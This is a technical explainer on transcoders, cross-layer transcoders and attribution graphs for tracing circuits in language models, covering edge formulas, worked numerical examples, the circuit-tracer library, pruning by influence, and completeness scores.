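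### What the constant weights can reveal

Virtual weights depend only on the model and its transcoders, so a researcher can examine them without running a prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same calculation to tokens, taking the inner product of each token's embedding with a feature's encoder vector, and call the resulting list a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

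To find out how far this kind of evidence goes, they tried to identify features without seeing any text that activated them. They could look at activations on a numbered example and at weights, but not at the words. One of these features was in the ninth layer. Tracing back from a token where it was active, they found:

- features for a semicolon at the same position
- a feature for years one token earlier
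- a surname feature two tokens earlier
- a feature for an opening parenthesis six tokens earlier

They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons inside citations. They then looked at the text that activated it most strongly, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Hiding the text from researchers guards against confirmation bias, since those who have seen it may notice only the connections that fit it. But features in the first layer often respond to a single token, so knowing which ones are active nearly reveals the words. Six of the case studies therefore withheld that information too.

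In a second study, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a known circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Earlier research had found that the eleventh MLP plays an important part in this circuit. They ran 100 prompts of this form, ranked the MLP's transcoder features and its neurons by how much their activations varied, and set all but the top few to zero. When fewer than 24 were kept, features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. The most variable features were active on years in a certain range and raised the scores of later years, which suggests a simple way the model might make the comparison.

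This account is also incomplete. Performance dropped sharply when Dunefsky and colleagues added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, and the transcoder never recovered the original model's full performance. They also show results without that feature, but they identified it as harmful only after seeing the drop.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues changed where a feature can write. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream that the features at layer $\ell$ read, their activations and the predicted MLP output are

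$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

All layers train together. The loss adds the reconstruction error over every MLP output $y^{\ell}$ to a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

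Here $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the norm of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about the same penalty however active it is. The penalty therefore acts roughly like a count of active features and does little to shrink strong activations.

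The virtual weight between two CLT features adds up every decoder vector that reaches the stream before $t$ reads it:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

For example, let $s$ be at layer 3 and $t$ at layer 6. If the decoder vectors of $s$ for layers 3, 4 and 5 have inner products of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 with $e_t$, the weight is 0.6. The decoder vectors for layer 6 and later don't count because $t$ reads the stream before the MLPs in those layers write to it.

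Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on their 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable Anthropic model. The largest ones had these statistics:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

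The error on Haiku is almost twice as large, even though its dictionary has three times as many features and more of them are active. Larger dictionaries did reduce the error on both models.

A more demanding test replaces all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with CLT reconstructions and checks whether the most likely next token stays the same. It did on 50% of test prompts. The prompts excluded tokens that the original model got wrong and tokens that it predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the test left out many easy cases. The test is also hard because errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, which don't contain these errors. Still, a replacement that picks a different token on half of these prompts can't be used alone in place of the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back in when they study a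 particular prompt.

### What the extra decoders gain and cost

The simplest alternative to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a separate transcoder for each MLP, called a per-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders and with the model's own neurons. For the neurons, they set every activation below a threshold to zero. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated interpretability scores, and both did much better than neurons.

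CLTs also make graphs easier to follow by shortening their paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the input tokens to the output was 2.3 edges long with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Part of the difference comes from amplification, in which similar features activate one another layer after layer. The per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced it with features at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

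Long chains take more work to read, and if the dictionary misses the feature at one step, the researcher can't trace the chain any further back. A short path, however, may skip steps that the model really takes.

Because of its extra decoder vectors, a CLT has $(L+1)/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features at each of $L$ layers. For the 17 MLPs of the 18-layer model, that is nine times as many. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training data, they estimate about 3,844 hours.

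They nevertheless found that CLTs matched or beat per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, depending on the measure, because a CLT needs fewer total features for the same performance. They also say that per-layer transcoders, and even raw neurons, can produce useful graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by other researchers, uses the simpler per-layer design to trace circuits in the open Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 features in each ReLU transcoder.

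### Transcoders compared with SAEs

An SAE receives the MLP's output and only has to compress it, while a transcoder has the harder task of computing that output from the MLP's input. This could make transcoders less accurate, but published comparisons disagree about whether they are.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced the MLP's output with the reconstructions and measured the model's prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens. At the same level of sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. But they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, and they acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

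*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, made a more controlled comparison in the image generator FLUX.1, using identical architectures and training setups, and found that transcoders matched SAEs or did slightly better. Reconstruction accuracy doesn't seem to strongly favor either method, so the choice depends more on whether a researcher needs edges through the MLP.

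To compare interpretability, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features and judged each one without knowing its origin. They considered 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Two ways to change the training

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduced the skip transcoder, an idea of Nora Belrose's that adds a linear path from input to output:

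$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

If part of the MLP's computation is close to linear, the skip matrix can approximate that part, and the features only need to account for the rest. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, the skip matrix improves reconstruction without lowering interpretability scores, and it removes the disadvantage transcoders sometimes have against SAEs.

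The skip path also changes the edges. If one skip transcoder lies between $s$ and $t$, the direct weight from $s$ to $t$ becomes $e_t \cdot (I + W_{\text{skip}})\,d_s$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The weight is still the same on every prompt, but part of it now represents computation inside the MLP that no feature describes. A skip transcoder may therefore leave a smaller error but explain less of how $s$ influences $t$.

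*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the MLP and jointly trains one SAE on its input and another on its output. Along with reconstruction error, the training penalizes the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, and each entry is an edge. Both SAEs use the TopK rule, which keeps at most $k$ features active on each token, so at most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero (1,024 for $k = 32$), and training pushes most of those towards zero.

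This method addresses a problem that transcoders leave open, which is that a great many earlier features can each contribute a little to a later one. It produces fewer edges, but their weights can change from one prompt to the next because the derivatives still pass through the MLP's neurons, whereas a transcoder's edges have constant weights.

### The case for going back to neurons

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons suffice for subject-verb agreement, which makes neurons a serious alternative to all these dictionaries. Neurons did poorly in the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because reproducing an MLP's output on arbitrary text takes far more neurons than accounting for one grammatical choice.

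In an October 2026 essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the usual objection to neurons, which is that nobody can interpret them. In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he estimates from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.

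Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from generalization, and much less from superposition. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones. In his example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would conclude that the neuron responds to unrelated things.

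He also returned to GPT-2 XL, in which he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because he used much better AI tools the second time and the standard for success may also have changed.

The main disagreement is over what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the transcoder paper with Dunefsky, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He also worries that partly understanding a neuron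 won't give a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination.

With a loose definition, an edge in circuit tracing again doesn't show which of the patterns a neuron responds to was responsible. Weak activations also matter, because many small contributions can add up to a large share of a preactivation, and a label for the neuron's main pattern may not cover them. Many recent models, including Qwen3, also have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. An earlier neuron's effect on that product is no longer its activation times a constant.

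Transcoder features don't always have a single clear meaning either. In the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues grouped several features under his name, and one of them responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Cammarata's audit covers what neurons mean but doesn't test the edges between them, so it doesn't show whether neurons or transcoder features are better for tracing. He describes his essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper has not yet appeared. A direct test would be to trace the same prompts with both neurons and transcoder features, then check which graphs better predict the effects of interventions.

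## Computing the edges of an attribution graph on one prompt

An attribution graph describes a single forward pass. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on a prompt, express the run in terms of transcoder features, and compute how much each active feature contributed directly to every later one. They hold the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values from that run. Each contribution is then an exact term in a sum, whereas the edges Marks and colleagues draw between SAE features are estimates.

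### Rewriting the model for one prompt

The researcher first runs an ordinary forward pass of the original model on the prompt and records the attention pattern of every head (how much each position attends to itself and to each earlier position), the number that each normalization step divides by, and the input and output of every MLP. The researcher then feeds the MLP inputs into the transcoder to get the activation of every feature at every token position.

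Ameisen and colleagues use these records to define a local replacement model, which differs from the original in three ways:

1. The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) take the place of the MLPs.
2. A fixed error vector at each layer and position makes up the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Attention patterns and normalization denominators keep their recorded values.

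The error vectors guarantee that the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original activations and logits on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. If none of the transcoder's features were active, the error vectors would supply the MLP outputs and the logits would still match, but the graph would explain almost nothing.

Freezing the attention patterns makes attention linear. Each head uses a softmax to compute how much weight to give each position, then copies information from those positions through a fixed matrix called the OV matrix. When the pattern is frozen, only the copying remains, which is a weighted sum of linear maps.

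Normalization needs the same treatment because it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's own size, so changing one of the vectors that sum to the stream also rescales the others. Fixing the denominator removes this interaction. Mazur and colleagues, who apply the method to the image generator FLUX.1, point out that nothing else in LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, has to be frozen, because the mean it subtracts is already linear in its input. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the scaling factor from the ratio of the stream vector's lengths before and after normalization.

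The result is a large network that spans all the token positions. Its inputs are the prompt's tokens, its neurons are the active features, and its error vectors act like biases. The only remaining nonlinearity is the rule that turns each feature's preactivation into an activation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the network to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it further away. They also warn that matching the original model's outputs doesn't guarantee that the network uses the same mechanisms.

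### Four types of node

The graph has four types of node. Each node writes a vector to the residual stream, reads from the stream along some direction, or does both.

| Node | One for each | Writes | Reads along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token in the prompt | the token's embedding | nothing |
| Feature | active feature at each position | its activation times its decoder vectors | its encoder vector |
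| Error | layer and position | the error vector | nothing |
| Output | likely next token | nothing | the token's unembedding vector |

An unembedding vector is the part of the model's final matrix that produces one token's logit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first subtracts the average unembedding vector from it. This removes contributions that change every logit equally, which don't affect the model's probabilities.

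A feature active at three positions gets three nodes, since its inputs and effects can differ at each position. Error nodes have no incoming edges because they are recorded constants, so a path traced backward ends if it reaches one.

With around a hundred active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 feature nodes, which form roughly half a million pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges.

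### The edge formula

Let $s$ be a feature at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, with activation $a_s$, and let $t$ be a feature at a later layer $\ell_t$ and at position $c_t$, which is the same position or a later one. The edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top}\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian from the MLP output that $s$ writes to, to the input that $t$ reads from. The triangle indicates that everything nonlinear is frozen. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same construction, with the matrix running from the output of one MLP to the input of a later one.

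Read from right to left, the formula takes the direction that activates $t$, maps it back through the model to where $s$ writes its output, and measures how well the decoder vector of $s$ aligns with the result.

As with virtual weights, the sum covers every layer where a CLT feature writes before $t$ reads the stream. The output $s$ writes at an early layer can pass through more attention layers before reaching $t$ than its output at a later layer, so each decoder vector needs its own Jacobian. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has a single term, the product of one decoder vector, one Jacobian and one encoder vector. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for models that take images as well as text.

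Edges from embeddings and error nodes follow the same pattern, except that the node's whole vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors. For an edge into an output node, the unembedding vector replaces $e_t$.

### What the Jacobian adds up

The frozen Jacobian is a sum over every route that information can take from the source to the target without passing through an MLP. A route makes one step per block. In each step it either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through one attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and OV matrix:

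$$J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = \begin{cases} I & \text{residual step} \\ \alpha_i\, W_{OV}^{h_i} & \text{step through head } h_i \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the routes, and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight that head $h_i$ gives to the position it copies from. The formula leaves out the frozen normalization factors, which only rescale the vectors.

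A small invented case shows how this works. Two attention layers separate $s$, at the first token, from $t$, at the second. Each layer has one head whose OV matrix is the identity. In the first layer, the second token splits its attention equally between the first token and itself. In the second layer, it gives 0.2 to the first token and 0.8 to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1. There are four routes from $s$ to $t$:

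- cross to the second token in the first layer, then stay in the stream: 0.5
- cross in the first layer, then pass through the second head, which attends to its own position: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- stay in the stream in the first layer, then cross in the second: 0.2
- pass through the first head without changing position, then cross in the second layer: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2

The Jacobian is therefore 1.3 times the identity matrix.

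Listing routes like this soon becomes impossible, because ten layers with 12 heads each already give more than a trillion routes from one token to the next. Multiplying the layers together one at a time gives the same sum without listing the routes.

When both features are at the same position, the route that stays in the residual stream contributes $d_s \cdot e_t$, the constant weight described in the previous section. Attention heads that attend to their own position can add to this weight, so an edge within one position may also vary with the prompt. Because the formula combines all the routes, an edge doesn't show which heads carried the information.

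### The edges add up to the preactivation

Each route from one feature to another is linear, so the preactivation of $t$ splits into one term for each source, plus a constant:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

This identity holds exactly, as long as the sum includes the embedding and error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues write it without the constant because their encoder has no bias. Mazur and colleagues include a constant, which they call the effective bias. It contains every term that doesn't depend on a source node: the encoder's bias, the decoder biases of earlier transcoders, and the constant parts of normalization and attention. The graph doesn't attribute the effective bias to any node, so the edges into a feature can sum to much more than its preactivation.

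The identity applies to the preactivation, not the activation. Suppose one source contributes 3 to a ReLU feature, another contributes −2, and the bias is −2. The preactivation is −1 and the activation is 0. The terms 3, −2 and −2 explain why the feature is off, but there is no sensible way to divide an activation of 0 among them. Mazur and colleagues give this as one reason for decomposing the preactivation, which stays informative even when the feature is inactive. But the language-model graphs contain only active features, so they omit any feature that inhibition has switched off.

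The identity is also a useful check on the code. If a feature's incoming edges and bias don't add up to the preactivation recorded during the forward pass, the code has a bug.

### One backward pass gives every edge into a node

In the edge formula, the product of the Jacobian and $e_t$ is the same vector for all sources that write to the same layer and position. Once a researcher has computed this vector for every layer and position, each edge into $t$ takes only an inner product.

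Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network is trained, calculates all these vectors at once. It starts from a single number at the end of a computation and works backwards, finding how that number depends on every earlier vector. Here the single number is the preactivation of $t$. The procedure has three steps:

1. Place $e_t$ as the gradient at the point where $t$ reads the residual stream.
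2. Run the backward pass through the original model, with attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs treated as constants. The result is a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position.
3. Take the inner product of each node's written vector with the gradient at the place where it writes.

The frozen model is linear between one feature and the next, so its slope is the same for small and large changes. Multiplying the gradient by the written vector therefore gives the exact contribution. This avoids the error described in an earlier section, which occurs when a gradient is used to estimate the effect of a large change on a curved function.

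Treating the MLP outputs as constants keeps the edge direct, because it blocks the influence of $s$ on $t$ through other features.

Mazur and colleagues compute these edges without running the local replacement model. They cache everything they need from one forward pass of the original model, then run the backward passes through that model's attention layers and residual connections. The transcoder supplies only the feature activations, the error vectors and the vectors at the two ends of each edge.

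Computing the whole graph takes one backward pass per target. For a prompt with 1,000 active features, that is about 1,000 passes, compared with half a million if a researcher tested each pair separately. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features, and most of it goes to the model's own backward pass.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes reduce the computation further by working back from the output. They compute the edges into the output nodes, then the edges into the features that influence the output most, and update which nodes to process next as they discover new ones. This finds the most important parts of the graph first. Dunefsky and colleagues had already traced individual paths in a similar way, by finding what contributed to a feature, making that contributor the new target, and repeating.

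### A worked example

Consider an invented model whose residual stream has only two dimensions. Its features follow the ReLU rule, and normalization plays no part. Three features are active:

- A is at an earlier token. It has activation 4 and decoder vector (1, 0.5).
- B is at the final token. It has encoder vector (1, 0), bias −0.5 and decoder vector (0, 1).
- C is also at the final token, in a later layer. It has encoder vector (0.5, 1) and no bias.

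Between the layers of A and B, one attention head copies information from the earlier token to the final token, with attention weight 0.5 and an identity OV matrix. The only other contribution comes from an error node in a layer before B, which adds (0.3, 0) at the final token.

A writes 4 × (1, 0.5) = (4, 2) at its own position. The head halves this and adds (2, 1) to the stream at the final token. B reads only the first coordinate, so its incoming edges are 2.0 from A and 0.3 from the error node. With the bias, its preactivation is

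$$2.0 + 0.3 - 0.5 = 1.8$$

This is positive, so B has activation 1.8 and writes (0, 1.8). C then reads the sum of everything at the final token. Its incoming edges are

$$\begin{aligned} A \to C:&\quad (2,\,1)\cdot(0.5,\,1) = 2.0 \\ B \to C:&\quad (0,\,1.8)\cdot(0.5,\,1) = 1.8 \\ \text{error} \to C:&\quad (0.3,\,0)\cdot(0.5,\,1) = 0.15 \end{aligned}$$

which add up to an activation of 3.95.

A single backward pass gives the same three edges into C. The gradient is (0.5, 1) where C reads the stream, and it stays the same back along the final token's position. Its inner products with (0, 1.8) and (0.3, 0) are 1.8 and 0.15. To reach the earlier token, the gradient passes through the head, which multiplies it by 0.5 to give (0.25, 0.5). The inner product of this gradient with A's output, (4, 2), is 2.0.

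If B's output were not treated as a constant, the gradient would also flow back through B. It would be (1.5, 1) before B and (0.75, 0.5) at the earlier token, and A's inner product would be 4.0. That number combines A's direct effect on C with its effect through B, so listing it alongside the edge from B to C would count part of the influence twice.

### What happens when A is removed

If a researcher sets A to zero, a purely linear calculation from the edges predicts that C falls by 4.00. A contributes 2.0 to C directly. It also contributes 2.0 to B, and each unit of B adds 1 to C, so A contributes another 2.0 through B.

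Removing A actually lowers C by 3.80 in the local replacement model. Without A, the preactivation of B is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so its activation is 0. Only the error node still contributes to C, which drops from 3.95 to 0.15. For the linear prediction to hold, B would have to fall by 2.0, to −0.2, but a ReLU feature's activation can't go below zero. B falls by only 1.8, which accounts for the 0.20 difference between the predicted and actual falls in C.

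If the researcher only halves A, B falls to 0.8 and C falls by 2.00 to 1.95, which matches the linear prediction exactly. The prediction holds as long as every feature along the way stays active.

With the JumpReLU rule, the linear prediction can also underestimate the effect of an intervention. Suppose B has a threshold of 1. On the original prompt, its preactivation of 1.8 is above the threshold, so the graph is the same as before. When the researcher halves A, however, B's preactivation falls to 0.8, which is below the threshold, and B switches off. C falls by 2.80 to 1.15, whereas the linear prediction is a fall of 2.00. This error can't be predicted from the edges alone, because they don't record how close a feature is to its threshold.

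These figures also assume that the rest of the frozen model stays the same. In the original model, removing A could change how much the final token attends to the earlier one, the normalization denominators, and the part of the MLP's output that the error vector represents. The edge from A to C still gives A's exact contribution to C's value of 3.95 in the local replacement model, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the original model would respond to the removal in the same way.

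### How circuit-tracer builds a graph

Researchers can run this procedure on open models with a free library. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as part of the company's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research built a version for the website Neuronpedia, where users can generate graphs without writing code.

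A *circuit-tracer* user loads a model with its transcoders and supplies a prompt. Earlier tools for SAE features also needed a dataset and a metric. *circuit-tracer* instead starts from the logits of the most likely next tokens, using as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. To study a particular choice, such as "is" against "are", a user can start from the difference between the two logits.

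*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains how the library does the calculation in PyTorch, a neural network framework. The library detaches the attention patterns, normalization denominators and feature activations, so PyTorch treats them as constants. For each target, it takes the inner product of the target's input vector with the residual stream and runs a backward pass from the result. It then multiplies the gradient at each earlier node by the vector that node writes. This gives the target's edges, which the library stores in an adjacency matrix, a table with an entry for every pair of nodes.

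The library processes the output nodes first, then the features with the most influence on the output. It updates this ranking as it goes and stops after 7,500 features by default. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, a package built from a fork of the code, lists a default batch size of 256 for the backward passes, so 7,500 features take about 30 batches.

The limit matters mostly for long prompts. With a hundred active features per token, a 500-token prompt would have 50,000 feature nodes. A matrix of all their pairs would have 2.5 billion entries and take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A matrix for 7,500 features would take up 225 megabytes.

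The transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so Hanna and colleagues keep the decoder vectors on disk by default and load them onto the GPU only when needed. They recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, attribution took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

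Hanna and colleagues had tested models with up to 14 billion parameters when they published their paper. PyPI also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The Gemma 3 models need an alternative backend that is slower and still experimental.

Tracing an image generator takes far more computation. At the resolution that Mazur and colleagues use, FLUX.1 has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, and a graph for one image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes. They allow at most 1,000 backward passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU.

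Stopping early leaves some features in the graph without incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues count these features as errors when they estimate which nodes matter most. Mazur and colleagues merge the features' contributions into separate error nodes, which keeps the sums nearly unchanged and shows how much of the target's preactivation comes from untraced features.

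## Reducing a graph to the paths that matter

An attribution graph with millions of edges is too large to read, and most of its edges contribute little to the output. Researchers therefore prune the graph, then group the remaining features.

A strong edge may lead to a feature that has no effect on the output, so deleting the weakest edges isn't enough. Dunefsky and colleagues traced paths backwards from a target, kept only the $N$ strongest at each length, and merged them into one graph. This can miss a feature that acts through many weak paths, since each path may fall outside the top $N$ even if their sum is large. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by measuring each node's influence over all paths at once.

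### Adding up every path

The calculation starts with a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ that has a row for each target and a column for each source. Each entry is the absolute value of an edge, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target:

$$\mathbf{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_r |A_{r \to t}|}$$

An entry of 0.3 means that 30% of the target's input, ignoring signs, comes directly from that source. Multiplying the entries along a path gives the path's strength. The matrix $\mathbf{A}^2$ adds up all paths of two edges, $\mathbf{A}^3$ all paths of three, and so on. The total is the influence matrix:

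$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

The series ends because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. The row of $\mathbf{B}$ for an output token lists every node's influence on that token's logit. If the graph has several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. (Their pseudocode multiplies $\mathbf{B}$ by the probabilities from the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero because output nodes have no outgoing edges.)

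Take the example from the previous section, with C now as the output. Features A and B are unrelated to the matrices in bold. The edges into C were 2.0 from A, 1.8 from B and 0.15 from the error node, which become shares of 0.506, 0.456 and 0.038. The edges into B were 2.0 from A and 0.3 from the error node, or 0.870 and 0.130. B's bias isn't an edge, so it gets no share. The influences on C are

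$$\begin{aligned} \text{A:}&\quad 0.506 + 0.456 \times 0.870 = 0.903 \\ \text{B:}&\quad 0.456 \\ \text{error node:}&\quad 0.038 + 0.456 \times 0.130 = 0.097 \end{aligned}$$

The numbers for A and the error node add up to 1 because every path in this graph starts at one of them. B only passes on what it receives, so its 0.456 is already included in those two numbers.

### Pruning nodes, then edges

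Ameisen and colleagues prune in two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the highest, up to 80% of the sum of all the influence scores.
2. Recalculate the shares and influences in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it enters, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total. For an edge into an output node, the token's probability takes the place of the influence.

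Pruning with these defaults typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

The sum of influence scores counts the same influence again at each node along a path, so keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output. In the example, the three scores add up to 1.456, of which A accounts for 62% and A and B together account for 93%. A threshold of 80% therefore keeps only A and removes the path through B, even though that path carries 0.397 of A's influence. A threshold of 95% keeps A and B and drops the error node.

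In image generators, the same feature is often active at many positions. Mazur and colleagues first merge all the nodes for a feature into a single node that records the feature's activation at each position. This reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to 900–1,000, but leaves 270,000–410,000 edges to prune.

### Measuring what the graph explains

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens, as opposed to error nodes:

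- The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that traces back to the input tokens through features. The rest traces back to error nodes.
- The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs and finds the fraction that doesn't come from error nodes. It then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the output.

If A in the example were a token's embedding, the replacement score would be 0.903. The completeness score is 0.933. It is the weighted average of the 96.2% of C's input that comes from A and B, with weight 1, and the 87.0% of B's input that comes from A, with weight 0.456.

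The gap between completeness and the replacement score widens on longer paths. Suppose a token feeds a chain of four features that ends at the output. Each feature, and the output, gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, because each of the five steps passes on 90% of the token's remaining influence.

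Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from two kinds of dictionary on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The completeness scores were close, at 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths, which give error nodes more chances to enter, and this probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores.

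The scores also show how much pruning costs if the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report the following results for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default keeps fewer than a quarter as many nodes as the 0.95 threshold, and its completeness is 0.17 lower. That seems reasonable for someone who has to inspect every node by hand. But at a completeness of 0.70, almost a third of the input to the important nodes comes from outside the graph, so a feature's absence from a pruned graph is weak evidence that it played no part.

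No threshold helps if the dictionary has missed the relevant features. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request, written with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, for an Office macro that searches for passwords. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The trace ended at these nodes, so they couldn't tell what in the request had activated the refusal features. Such text is rare in training data, which probably explains why the transcoder reconstructed it badly.

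Both scores describe the local replacement model, so even a high score doesn't show that the original model works the same way. Still, influence predicts the effects of ablations better than direct edges alone do.

### What unsigned influence hides

Influence ignores whether an edge excites or inhibits its target. In the first section's example, $s$ contributed +1 to $t$ directly and −1.5 through $m$, while other inputs contributed 3. The absolute values sum to 5.5, so the influence of $s$ on $t$ is $(1 + 1.5)/5.5 = 0.45$. Removing $s$ raises $t$ by 0.5, so this high influence does not mean that $s$ supports $t$.

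If the contribution through $m$ were −1, the two paths would cancel and removing $s$ would leave $t$ unchanged, but the influence of $s$ would still be $2/5 = 0.4$. A node can remain after pruning even if its total effect is zero. Keeping such a node may be useful, since both paths are real and a reader may want to see them, but influence is a poor predictor of the effect of an ablation in these cases.

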